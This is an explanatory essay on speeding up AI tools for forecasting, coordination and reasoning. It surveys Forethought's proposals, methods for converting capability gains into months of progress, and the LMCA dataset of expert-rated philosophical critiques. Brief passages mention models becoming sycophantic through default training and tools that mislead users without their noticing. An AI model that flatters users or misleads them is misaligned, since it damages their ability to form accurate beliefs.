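# Practical ways to bring forward AI tools for reasoning, forecasting, coordination and decision-making

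## What it means to bring an AI application forward

An AI application is a particular use of an AI system, such as translating contracts or writing code. General progress in AI makes more applications possible each year, but it does not determine which ones people build first or how soon anyone relies on them. Bringing an application forward means making it available, or getting it into use, earlier than would otherwise happen. A lever is anything a person or organisation can do to achieve this. Much of the writing on how to do this deliberately comes from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with rapid AI progress. This work concentrates on epistemic applications, which help people form accurate beliefs, and coordination applications, which help parties find, make or verify agreements.

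Suppose an AI company has finished a new model and must decide whether to release it. Its testers have found that the model can sometimes break into poorly defended computer networks, and they disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. A rival will release something similar within weeks. The security team wants a delay, the product team does not, and the managers go with the case they find more persuasive. With an AI forecaster that has a public record on several thousand earlier questions, the managers could also ask how likely a serious attack using the model is within six months if they release today, and how likely if they first spend eight weeks on safeguards. The forecaster answers 9% and 3% (invented figures) and gives its reasoning. The managers may still release today, but they can now weigh eight weeks of delay against six percentage points of risk, and the forecaster's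 record gives both teams a reason to take the numbers seriously.

Timing matters because a forecaster that becomes this good two months after the meeting is too late to inform the decision. Even if it is ready in time, its record on ordinary questions is only indirect evidence of how well it can forecast rare disasters. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), observed that developers can tell whether they have built a powerful technology much more easily than whether they have correctly forecast that releasing it would end in catastrophe.

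### The 2025 proposal

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues that people worried about existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) should put far more effort into speeding up selected AI applications. It suggests that about 30% of people in that field should already be focusing on this. It groups the promising applications into clusters.

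The epistemic cluster contains forecasters, fact-checkers, systems that rate other AI systems for truthfulness, and aids to moral and philosophical reflection. The coordination cluster contains negotiation tools, systems that verify compliance with treaties, and tools for "structured transparency", which let an inspector confirm one agreed fact without seeing everything else. The last cluster targets specific risks through automated AI safety research, information security and monitoring for dangerous pathogens. On Forethought's podcast, Vaintrob called it "sort of a cop-out cluster", since it amounts to automating whatever important work a person is already doing. Tools for reasoning, forecasting, coordination and decision-making belong to the first two clusters.

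Vaintrob's sketch of automated negotiation shows what a coordination tool might do. Talks between many parties are slow because each new proposal takes weeks of research and informal discussion, so negotiators test only a few. If each party gave an AI delegate its preferences and limits on what to disclose, the delegates could work through a very large number of proposals and bring back a candidate for the humans to accept or refuse. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) includes an epistemic tool called "ambient superforecasting", in which a user types a question as if into a search engine and gets back probabilities as good as those of the best human forecasters. These are product designs, which Forethought presents as early sketches.

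### How a model becomes a tool

Most such tools would start from a general-purpose model, which developers build in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous quantity of text and other material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Because pre-training improves nearly every later use, it is a poor stage for favouring forecasting over, say, advertising. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt set aside learning algorithms and most work on model architecture for a similar reason.

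Post-training is further training of a pre-trained model, and at this stage a developer can begin to favour one use. Fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples, such as a few thousand well-reasoned forecasts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers don't need to write out the right answers, but they do need a way to score the outputs. A program can score mathematics or code, while for other tasks developers often use human ratings. Post-training can be done on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers fine-tuning highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, generated with stronger models.

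Scaffolding adds software around a model without changing the model itself. A scaffold for forecasting might fetch recent news, ask the model how often similar events have happened, then run it ten times and average the answers. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model. More of it lets the model reason at greater length or make more attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rough estimate, based on earlier studies, that ten times the inference compute on a task often helps as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute. Users who can pay for more inference can therefore get some of the performance of a bigger model without waiting for one.

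According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and initial training runs. This helps anyone who wants to speed up a particular application, because these are the stages where they can direct effort at it.

All of this work depends on being able to tell better systems from worse ones. Developers can compare systems using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. High scores can mislead, though. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap" between test performance and practical usefulness, caused partly by test questions appearing in the models' training data.

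Forecasting has an unusually clear measure of accuracy, the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

- A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens.
- The same forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

The score is averaged over many questions and does not reward false confidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 90% can expect a worse score of 0.25, the same as for saying 50%. Calibration is a narrower property. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated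 but does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

### Where someone can push

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt group the ways to bring an AI application forward by the inputs it needs, beginning with data and evaluation. To get AI systems that help people avoid large mistakes, someone could collect a dataset of identified errors. To automate research in a field, its researchers could save the working notes and conversations they now throw away. A good benchmark can do more than either, since it gives developers a target and, where scoring is automatic, lets a model improve by practising against it, as AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. They suggest that a prize for better benchmarks might sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly.

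Another way to bring an application forward is to improve its scaffolding or post-training. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that the next generation of models will make a clever scaffold obsolete, but they think the work can still be worth doing if the boost comes during a critical period or if the improved tool helps produce data that outlasts it.

Directing more compute to an AI application can also bring it forward, but this mostly requires persuading the people who control the compute. AI companies already use compute to generate training data and run reinforcement learning in areas they want to improve. As AI systems take over more of the research, changing a company's research priorities could become as easy as moving compute between projects, and the executives or officials who make that choice would largely determine which applications advance.

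The remaining barriers have little to do with AI. An AI forecaster may be accurate but have an interface that is too frustrating to use. An institution may lack staff who know how to question the forecasts, or may refuse to use the tool until someone builds a privacy system the institution accepts. Work on these problems can begin before the underlying models are good enough, so that they don't delay use once the models are ready.

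The weakest part of the proposal is its estimate of how much sooner a tool could arrive. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine moving a key application forward by decades. They think tools with obvious commercial value might be brought forward by a few weeks or months, since the market will soon fill the gap, and tools that are poorly rewarded or hard to envision by many months or even years. These are considered guesses, not based on measurements. The argument that small gains could matter is stronger. When capabilities change quickly, a few months can separate a weak tool from a strong one, and can determine whether a protective capability exists before the danger it addresses. Other systems may also have to be built on top of the tool, which takes more time.

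### Speeding up, slowing down and who must agree

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call their approach differential application development, a name that links it to older ideas. Differential technological development means bringing protective technologies forward and holding dangerous ones back, in any field. Def/acc (defensive acceleration) favours speeding up defensive technologies broadly. Differential application development is narrower than both because it covers only AI and only involves speeding up chosen applications. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) distinguishes it from attempts to favour safer paradigms, such as agents whose reasoning people can read, though an application in one generation of technology can become the paradigm of the next.

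Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt regard slowing down risky AI applications as part of a sensible portfolio, but less promising than speeding up beneficial ones. Slowing down more often needs consensus, because if someone talks one investor out of a risky product, another can still fund it. A single team can make a breakthrough, such as a better fact-checker, without anyone else's agreement. Trying to slow a technology down also puts a person in conflict with the many people who want it.

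This seems right about building tools but much less right about getting people to use them. A small group can publish a dataset without asking permission, but it cannot reserve computing power inside an AI company or make a ministry consult its forecaster. Vaintrob herself repeatedly worried about the adoption of both epistemic and coordination tools, and suggested improving the platforms people already use or building for specific decision-makers who want help.

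People with worse aims are also free to build without permission. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort others with credible threats. It therefore matters a good deal which coordination tools people accelerate.

The other half of the claim, that slowing down needs consensus, may be weaker than it looked in 2025. Avi Parrack, writing for Forethought in October 2026, argued that the United States has enough of a lead over China to pace frontier AI, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute. If so, one country could slow down without first reaching agreement with its main rival, though it would still have to get its own companies to slow down.

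### Which work is worth doing early

Developers can speed up work on an epistemic tool separately from other AI work only if the tool needs something different. Finnveden gave a reason to think it does. He contrasted "understanding", by which he meant forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, with "building", such as coding and biological research. Builders usually get quick feedback from experiments, can rely on precise mathematical models, and can divide the work into specialised parts. Understanding draws on messy evidence from many fields, and politics distorts it more. He acknowledged exceptions to each difference, but thought the differences held often enough that methods for one kind of work would not automatically suit the other.

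He then asked which projects would still matter after a few years of general progress. One test comes from AI's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use growing computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. Early work should therefore complement more compute instead of substituting for it. A hand-written procedure for estimating probabilities fails this test, while a system that automatically writes forecasting questions and later checks how they turned out passes, because more compute yields more questions to train on.

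Finnveden also advised against projects that industry has strong reasons to pursue anyway, such as agents that can carry out long tasks. He gave weight to work that shows important people what is coming, especially in AI companies and governments, which are likely to have early access to the strongest models and whose decisions he most wanted to be well informed. He was only moderately convinced by this approach, because a striking demonstration of AI forecasting might change few minds if officials judge AI by how clever the latest model generally seems. He expected friction in government in particular, and tentatively preferred to improve the tools elsewhere first.

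Finnveden's tests favor gains that last, while Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's 2025 proposal allows for a gain that soon disappears if it comes at the right moment. The disagreement is only partial, since Finnveden also saw value in temporary improvements, which leave behind people with useful skills. But it affects what to fund. Someone who expects the crucial decisions within a year or two need not worry much about obsolescence, while someone who expects them later should prefer datasets, benchmarks and experiments that cannot be rushed. Finnveden's example was training a model on text in chronological order so that researchers can test it on a "future" it has not seen, which the developer has to commit to before a large training run begins.

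### The moving bottleneck

In 2024 Finnveden worried that models might not yet be good enough for epistemic tools to be really helpful. By April 2026 he and Cotton-Barratt were arguing, in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, that model quality had been the central constraint two years earlier but no longer was. They thought many useful tools could probably run on existing models but still needed serious development effort. This is the judgment of two people close to the field, and they do not test it by building the tools. It does suggest that development work can now make these tools available sooner, which it could not do in 2024.

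They expect the constraint to move again as AI systems take over research and software development. Once compute can be used to automate product design, engineering and experiments, the main limit will be compute rather than development effort. That changes who can build the best tools. For example, a responsible organisation building a system to track misinformation today has an advantage in editorial judgment and expertise, but automation would shift the advantage towards whoever has the most money.

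Money does not determine whether people will trust an AI tool. Trust and use reinforce each other, so early tools shape what people come to rely on. This creates some risk of trust lock-in, where a mediocre or slanted tool keeps better ones out. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden still favour getting early versions into use where adoption is the main obstacle, because some tool will have the first-mover advantage anyway.

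The remaining constraint is ground truth, an independent answer to check a system's output against. Coding agents are good partly because it is easy to find out whether code works. Short-range forecasts can also be checked, after a wait. A forecast for the next century has a definite answer, but nobody can check it yet. For some questions it is unclear what checking would mean, such as whether a digital mind deserves moral consideration, or whether a new distinction in philosophy clarifies a problem or only seems to. "Wisdom-oriented" tools are meant to help with judgment on questions like these, which have no checkable answer.

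These tools can become moderately useful by drawing on the underlying model's general good sense. Improving them further is harder and risks epistemic misalignment, in which a tool misleads its users without their noticing. The simplest remedy is human judgment, provided through ratings, worked examples and developers' design decisions. This human work becomes relatively more expensive as machines do more of the rest. It also takes time that additional AI labour may do little to shorten, so Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden want people to start collecting such judgments now.

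## How to estimate the time a lever buys

Counterfactual acceleration is how much sooner an application arrives because someone helped. Nobody can observe when it would have arrived without that help, so every figure is an estimate. Estimates usually start from a measurable improvement, such as the change in a forecaster's score after extra post-training. If ordinary progress would have taken seven months to produce the same improvement, the lever brings the application forward by at most seven months.

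A lever may bring a tool forward by less than the measured gain. If another team would have released an equally good tool two months later, the lever brings the tool forward by only two months, however large the measured gain. Building time can also reduce the gain. If a scaffold with a measured gain of seven months takes four months to write and only works with the model it was written for, ordinary progress has covered four of those months before anyone can use it. The methods below measure an improvement in months of ordinary progress, before these deductions.

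### Dividing the gain by the trend

The simplest method is to divide the gain in score from a lever by the yearly rise in the best score. If the best score on a test rises by 12 points a year and a new training set adds 3 points, the training set is worth three months of progress.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, uses this method. It compares forecasting bots by peer score, which measures how much better a forecaster does than others answering the same questions. In a tournament in autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolding beat a bot without it by 5 to 11 points per question. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the scaffolding was worth roughly 6 to 12 months of model improvement, which the synthesis rounds to "around 9 months". The five bots were selected after the tournament, so their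 lead is probably partly luck, and a typical careful team should expect a smaller gain.

The gain and the trend have to come from the same kind of test. On ForecastBench, a separate forecasting benchmark, the best models' Brier scores were improving by 0.016 a year overall. On its questions from prediction markets, simple bots were improving by 0.036 a year. A lever that improved the Brier score by 0.01 would save seven and a half months at the slower rate and a little over three months at the faster one.

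Scores also bunch up near the top of a test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, modelled this with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply the score responds to capability, and σ is a function that converts any number to a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose capability rises steadily and takes the best score from 50% to 73% in one year and to 88% in the next (invented figures). A lever that adds five points at 50% is worth between two and three months. At 88% the same gain is worth about seven months, because the score will rise only seven points over the following year. Dividing the five points by the previous year's 15-point rise would wrongly give four months.

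Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which put them all on one scale of capability. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They found that the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. A lever that added 0.1 units would have bought more than three months before that change and less than two after it. A fixed improvement therefore buys less calendar time when general progress is faster, though each month may then matter more.

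The measurements are also noisy compared with the effects that matter here. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes a rescaled version of this measure. The best score on it rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. The ordinary GPT-5.5, released the same day, scored 158.6, so the Pro version was about two months ahead at that rate. But the confidence interval for the Pro version runs from 158.4 to 170.3, which is about nine months of progress. Some of that error probably affects both models equally and cancels in the comparison, but a two-month difference is still well within the uncertainty.

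Noise also makes it hard to check afterwards whether a lever worked. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but their method falsely detected one in 38% of runs where nothing had changed. A lever that moves one application forward by a few months would be far harder to detect.

### Converting the gain into training compute

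Many tools are too new to have a trend. For these, one can ask how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this the compute-equivalent gain and calculated it in four steps:

1. Measure how well a model trained with compute C performs without the technique.
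2. Measure how well it performs with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the improved performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) produced 100 candidate answers to each mathematical word problem, and a fine-tuned checker chose the most promising one. This outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning the checker took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but running the combined system used about 200 times as much compute as asking the model once.

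Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They had confidence in the general picture, but not much in the individual figures.

To turn such a gain into months, one needs the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency with which developers use it. If effective compute grows by a factor G each year, it has grown by G to the power t after t years. Setting that equal to the gain and solving for t gives:

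months = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(G)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5x a year. With efficiency growing 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x. A gain of 5 is then worth 12 × 1.61 / 2.71, or about 7 months, and a gain of 20 about 13 months. If effective compute grows 30x a year, the figures fall to about 6 and 11 months. Because the formula uses logarithms, quadrupling the gain from 5 to 20 less than doubles the time.

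Later measurements fall in the same range. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists a gain of roughly 10x on science and mathematics tests from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At 15x growth a year, that is about 10 months. Under the rough conversion rate in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, ten times the inference compute is equivalent to 5 to 10 months.

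These calculations most often go wrong at the third step. Sometimes a larger model without the technique performs about as well, so the two can be compared directly. Otherwise someone has to extrapolate. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain for Minerva, a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On a hard mathematics benchmark, direct comparison with a larger model showed that the fine-tuning was equivalent to increasing compute more than 67x. Extrapolation, assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, gave 1,700x instead, and 1.2 million x when the model also took a majority vote over many attempts. If compute grows 15x a year, a gain of 1.2 million x would mean more than five years. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these extrapolated figures implausibly high. On two easier benchmarks, the same fine-tuning produced a gain of only about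 5x.

That spread also shows that a gain can be specific to one kind of task. More training compute tends to help with nearly everything, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic. If we convert a gain on mathematics into months, we learn something about mathematics but very little about when a good negotiation assistant will arrive.

### Double counting and the dispute over efficiency

The formula can count the same progress twice. Effective compute grows partly because developers keep finding better ways to post-train models, and a lever may be one of those ways. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks when Davidson and colleagues wrote. Reasoning models now do this by default, so adding the instruction today would gain little.

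Leaving post-training out of the growth rate causes the opposite problem, because it makes ordinary progress look slower than it is and so overstates the months a lever buys. The 3x figure for efficiency has this flaw, since it comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others that covered only pre-training. The best available compromise is to use a growth rate that includes post-training and to measure the lever on top of the best current practice. The months from several levers shouldn't be added up, because nobody knows in general how such gains combine. A team that wants credit for two techniques has to test them together.

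Researchers disagree widely about how fast efficiency grows. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated it from their capability scale, treating capability as a straight-line function of the logarithm of training compute:

C = k ln(F) + b

F is the training compute, k is the benefit from more compute, and b captures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Llama models, which Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. The weak point is the estimate of k, since one family alone implied 4x a year and another implied 20x. The full range of uncertainty ran from 1x to 50x.

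Epoch AI's newsletter reviews this and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, though its author says the guess might change from one day to the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses about 10x for all effective compute, including hardware and spending, and calls this conservative.

Efficiency growth may also depend on compute growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer designs of language model in small experiments and found that the newer design's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Most of the gain at 2023 levels of compute came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and training data. If that is right, part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas comes from using old ones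 at larger scale. Efficiency growth would then slow down if compute growth did, and the same lever would buy more time. But the conclusion about large models depends on extrapolating from these small experiments across five orders of magnitude.

The table shows how much the choice of growth rate matters.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Basis | Value of a 5x gain | Value of a 20x gain |
|---|---|---|---|
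| 10x | *From AGI to ASI*, conservative | 8 months | 16 months |
| 15x | 5x compute, 3x efficiency | 7 months | 13 months |
| 30x | 5x compute, 6x efficiency (Ho and colleagues) | 6 months | 11 months |
| 50x | 5x compute, 10x efficiency (Epoch AI) | 5 months | 9 months |

The dispute affects the estimate less than its size suggests. A 5x gain saves about 8 months at the low end of Epoch AI's interval for efficiency (2x) and about 3.5 months at the high end (50x). The larger uncertainty is usually whether the gain is real and whether it carries over from the benchmark to the job.

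### Matching the frontier and moving it

Some of the highest estimates of efficiency growth are for a different quantity, the rate at which developers reduce the training compute needed to reach a level of capability that someone has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found reductions of 16x to 60x a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on the averaging method, and forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

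The underlying results were erratic, ranging from about 2x a year at one level of capability to about 30,000x at another. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suggested that two unusually inefficient models explained the result. The author removed them and still got 16x to 44x, and the critic withdrew that claim. Other objections stood, including that developers may tune later models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when they run.

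Catching up is easier than leading because the follower can learn from the leader's model. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a small model fine-tuned on detailed explanations written by larger ones. It roughly matched ChatGPT across a range of tests, a gain of about 10. By the formula, that is worth about 10 months at 15x growth. But Orca only made ChatGPT's existing abilities cheaper and added no new ones. The same technique can't improve the largest models because there is no better model for them to learn from.

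Cheaper copies can still bring use forward. A ministry that may not send confidential papers to an outside company could run a small model on its own machines, perhaps well before it could afford to run a large one. The time gained is measured against the date when the ministry would otherwise have had a suitable model. If its supplier has a fixed training budget and the compute required falls by 20x a year, a fivefold saving in compute makes the model available about six months sooner. A company whose managers already use the strongest model available would save money but gain no time.

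### Expert guesses

Some levers, such as teaching managers to get good work out of AI researchers, might save months without any benchmark showing it, so the time they buy can only be guessed directly. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* makes the most specific guess. It suggests that AI systems capable of macrostrategy, meaning research on big-picture questions such as how to govern digital beings, could arrive 3 to 6 months earlier. The speed-up would come from some combination of training data and benchmarks, scaffolds, better ways for AI researchers to build on each other's work, trained managers, and well over $100 million of spending on inference.

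Forethought gives no calculation for the range and does not divide the months among these measures. It also writes that "even 3-6 months earlier could be a huge deal", so it is hard to tell whether the range began as an estimate of what is achievable or of what would be worth having. Forethought is itself very interested in automating macrostrategy, so it isn't a neutral judge.

Running the compute formula backwards gives a rough check on the guess of 3 to 6 months. That corresponds to a gain of about 2 to 4 at 15x growth a year, or 2.3 to 5.5 at 30x. Many single techniques in the 2023 survey achieved larger gains, so the guess looks modest for the whole package.

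The gain may be smaller for macrostrategy, because the techniques in the survey mostly improved performance on tasks with checkable answers, and macrostrategy has few of those. Researchers have begun collecting expert ratings of arguments as a substitute, but Forethought thinks training would probably need dozens of times more of them. However, it also expects philosophy and strategic thinking to keep lagging behind skills that are cheaper to train. If ordinary progress on them is slow, the same improvement brings them forward by more months. An estimate of 3 to 6 months seems a reasonable placeholder, but a project would be poorly planned if it depended on the exact figure.

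The estimates by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt described earlier are guesses of the same kind, and 3 to 6 months falls within their range.

### How a few months could change the outcome

A short speed-up is most valuable when two developments are close together in time and their order matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool for spotting coordinated cyberattacks is expected to arrive 4 months after AI systems can carry out those attacks cheaply, and that the uncertainty about this gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12 months.

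The tool comes first if the gap is below zero, which is a third of a standard deviation below the average. The chance of that is about 37%. If someone brings the tool forward by 3 months without affecting the attacks, the average gap falls to 1 month, or a twelfth of a standard deviation. The chance that the tool comes first then rises by about ten percentage points, to about 47%.

The result depends heavily on how close the race is. If the average gap is 24 months and the standard deviation is unchanged, the 3 months raise the chance that the protective tool arrives first from about 2% to 4%. The standard deviation matters too. With an average gap of 4 months, the gain is 28 percentage points if the standard deviation is 3 months, but only about 3 points if it is 36 months, because the order is then close to a coin toss either way. Someone choosing which application to speed up should therefore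 look for a known danger with a protective tool expected slightly after it, rather than for the largest possible acceleration.

Forethought relies on this kind of reasoning when it argues against waiting until AI makes epistemic tools trivially cheap to build.

The example assumes that people start using the tool as soon as it arrives. If an agency takes a year to approve any new software, it still starts using the tool 3 months earlier, because the approval process also begins 3 months earlier. If the agency buys software only once a year, it may not start using the tool any earlier.

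### Objections to buying time

In its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Forethought accepts that strong and lasting boosts will be hard to achieve and considers several reasons why even small ones might fail. The most obvious reasons involve markets. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, and a charity that funds a better fact-checker may just displace a company that would have built one. Progress would then return to its old path unless the charity kept paying.

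Forethought replies that the market may take a year or two to adjust, and that people can choose applications the market pays little for. They can also build a demonstration that shows companies the value of a neglected tool, so that companies then help develop it. I would give the most weight to the advice about neglected applications, because the "year or two" is only an illustration. But markets often neglect a tool because few people want to pay for it, and people who don't want to pay for it may not want to use it either. The applications that could be brought forward the most could therefore also be the hardest to get people to use.

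Automation could also reduce the value of investing early. If AI systems can soon do a year's software development in a week, anyone will be able to repeat today's work cheaply. Forethought argues that some work will take longer to automate, particularly work that needs human input or experiments that run at biological speed. Polishing an interface is not that kind of work, so the case for doing it early depends on someone needing the interface before AI can build it quickly.

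New models can also make the work obsolete, either because it no longer functions with them or because it is no longer needed. Forethought's example is machine translation, where deep learning replaced earlier generations of tools. There was a milder case in Metaculus's first four quarterly tournaments, when simple bots using the newest models placed in the top five. Forethought suggests either aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, or investing in things that will stay useful when models change.

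A lasting boost can also help the application improve further, for instance when an early tool attracts users whose feedback makes the next version better. This compounding lengthens the period in which the tool might matter, though Forethought doesn't expect it to continue forever.

The objection about spillovers grows stronger when a lever works, because speeding up one application might speed up AI in general and leave less time to prepare for its dangers. For tools far from core AI research, such as negotiation assistants, Forethought expects this effect to be very small. Excitement about them could speed up AI by attracting investment, but the people who build them would be unavailable for other AI work, which would slow it down. Tools that automate research are more worrying because methods that work in one field may help automate another. Forethought would weigh any general speedup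 of AI against the benefit of having the tool sooner.

In the invented cyberattack example, if the work that brings the protective tool forward by 3 months also brings the attacks forward by 1 month, the net gain is 2 months, and the chance that the tool comes first rises to 43% instead of 47%. If both move forward by 3 months, the order doesn't change, and everyone has 3 months less to prepare in other ways.

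## Curated data: expert ratings of philosophical and strategic arguments

Post-training needs good examples or a way to score a model's attempts. Both are hard to get for many philosophical and strategic questions, because nobody knows the right answers. To get around this, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has built LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of arguments, criticisms of those arguments, and expert ratings of how good each criticism is.

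*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) defines a conceptual question as one that has no answer anyone can realistically check and no widely accepted method for settling it, but on which people can still make progress by weighing arguments. One example is whether humans have free will. The definition excludes the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof. Practical questions are often only partly conceptual. When a committee chooses a voting system, mathematics can show that two requirements are incompatible, but which one to give up is a conceptual question.

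The team worries that ordinary AI development will neglect these questions. It argues in *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a MATS page recruiting research fellows, that default training may do little for the relevant skills and could even damage them by making models sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Cooper adds that much AI safety work concerns systems more capable than any human, which have no obvious precedent, and that people might have to get some things right the first time.

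### Judging arguments instead of answers

LMCA relies on the idea that people can judge an argument even when they disagree about the conclusion. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most overall well-being. Bob could object that in some cases, such as killing one person to save five, most people's intuitions depend on more than the consequences. He could also object that utilitarianism has problems when the amounts of well-being are infinite.

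Alice and Bob can agree on much about these replies without agreeing about utilitarianism. Both replies are sensible if Alice hasn't already answered them. The one about intuitions challenges a more central part of her view, while the one about infinity is harder to argue with. If Alice had said she was only discussing finite cases, the reply about infinity would be nearly irrelevant. For this reason, LMCA always pairs a criticism with the text it criticises.

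As evidence, Cooper and colleagues note that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important. They offer less support for the claim that judging arguments well leads to better conclusions. They observe, correctly, that people typically reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments. But a model could rate every criticism of utilitarianism correctly and still weigh them together badly, and LMCA does not test how well models weigh arguments together.

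### How experts rate a critique

Each item in LMCA starts with a position, which can be a single claim or a long essay. The team adapted 168 positions from books, took 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and wrote 27 by hand. Most of the others came from students' coursework, language models or existing datasets.

A critique then tries to refute the position. Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version. The team had models generate many critiques, used its best AI judges to rate them, and looked for ones the judges disagreed on. It also kept some that the judges rated highly, whether or not they deserved it. This directs expert time towards critiques that are hard for models to assess.

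An expert reads the position and the critique without being told who or what wrote the critique, then gives seven scores between 0 and 1. A centrality score of 0.5 means that disproving the claims under attack would halve a reader's confidence in the position. Strength measures how far the critique disproves those claims. Multiplying the two scores gives the share of the position that the critique refutes, which is a quarter if both are 0.5. Raters often disagreed about how to divide the credit between centrality and strength, so the team compares only the product. The overall score starts from that product and is adjusted for insight, clarity and mistakes.

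Rating a short position and critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, and five other people rated fewer. When experts gave very different scores, they discussed why. Someone who had overlooked a point could add a new rating, but the dataset kept the original. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest AI judges.

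By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. At 5 to 15 minutes each, the ratings would have taken experts about 180 to 540 hours. The true figure is probably higher because longer texts take more time and this estimate excludes the discussions.

### The Aunt Dahlia argument

One position in the dataset tries to show that facts alone can establish a moral obligation, which many philosophers deny. It goes roughly like this:

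1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

On this view, both premises are factual, since one is that a person believes something and the other is that her beliefs are true. If so, the argument derives an "ought" from an "is".

The critique that the first premise already contains an "ought" is wrong, because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, and a person could accept it while thinking that Bertie has no obligation to marry anyone. Another critique is that the second premise, that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. That is a moral claim, so the argument assumed one from the start.

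Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the mistaken critique nearly full marks.

| Score | What it measures | Mistaken critique: Cooper | Mistaken critique: Opus 4 | Sound critique: Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique disproves those claims | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0 | 1 | 1 |
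| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what it means | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

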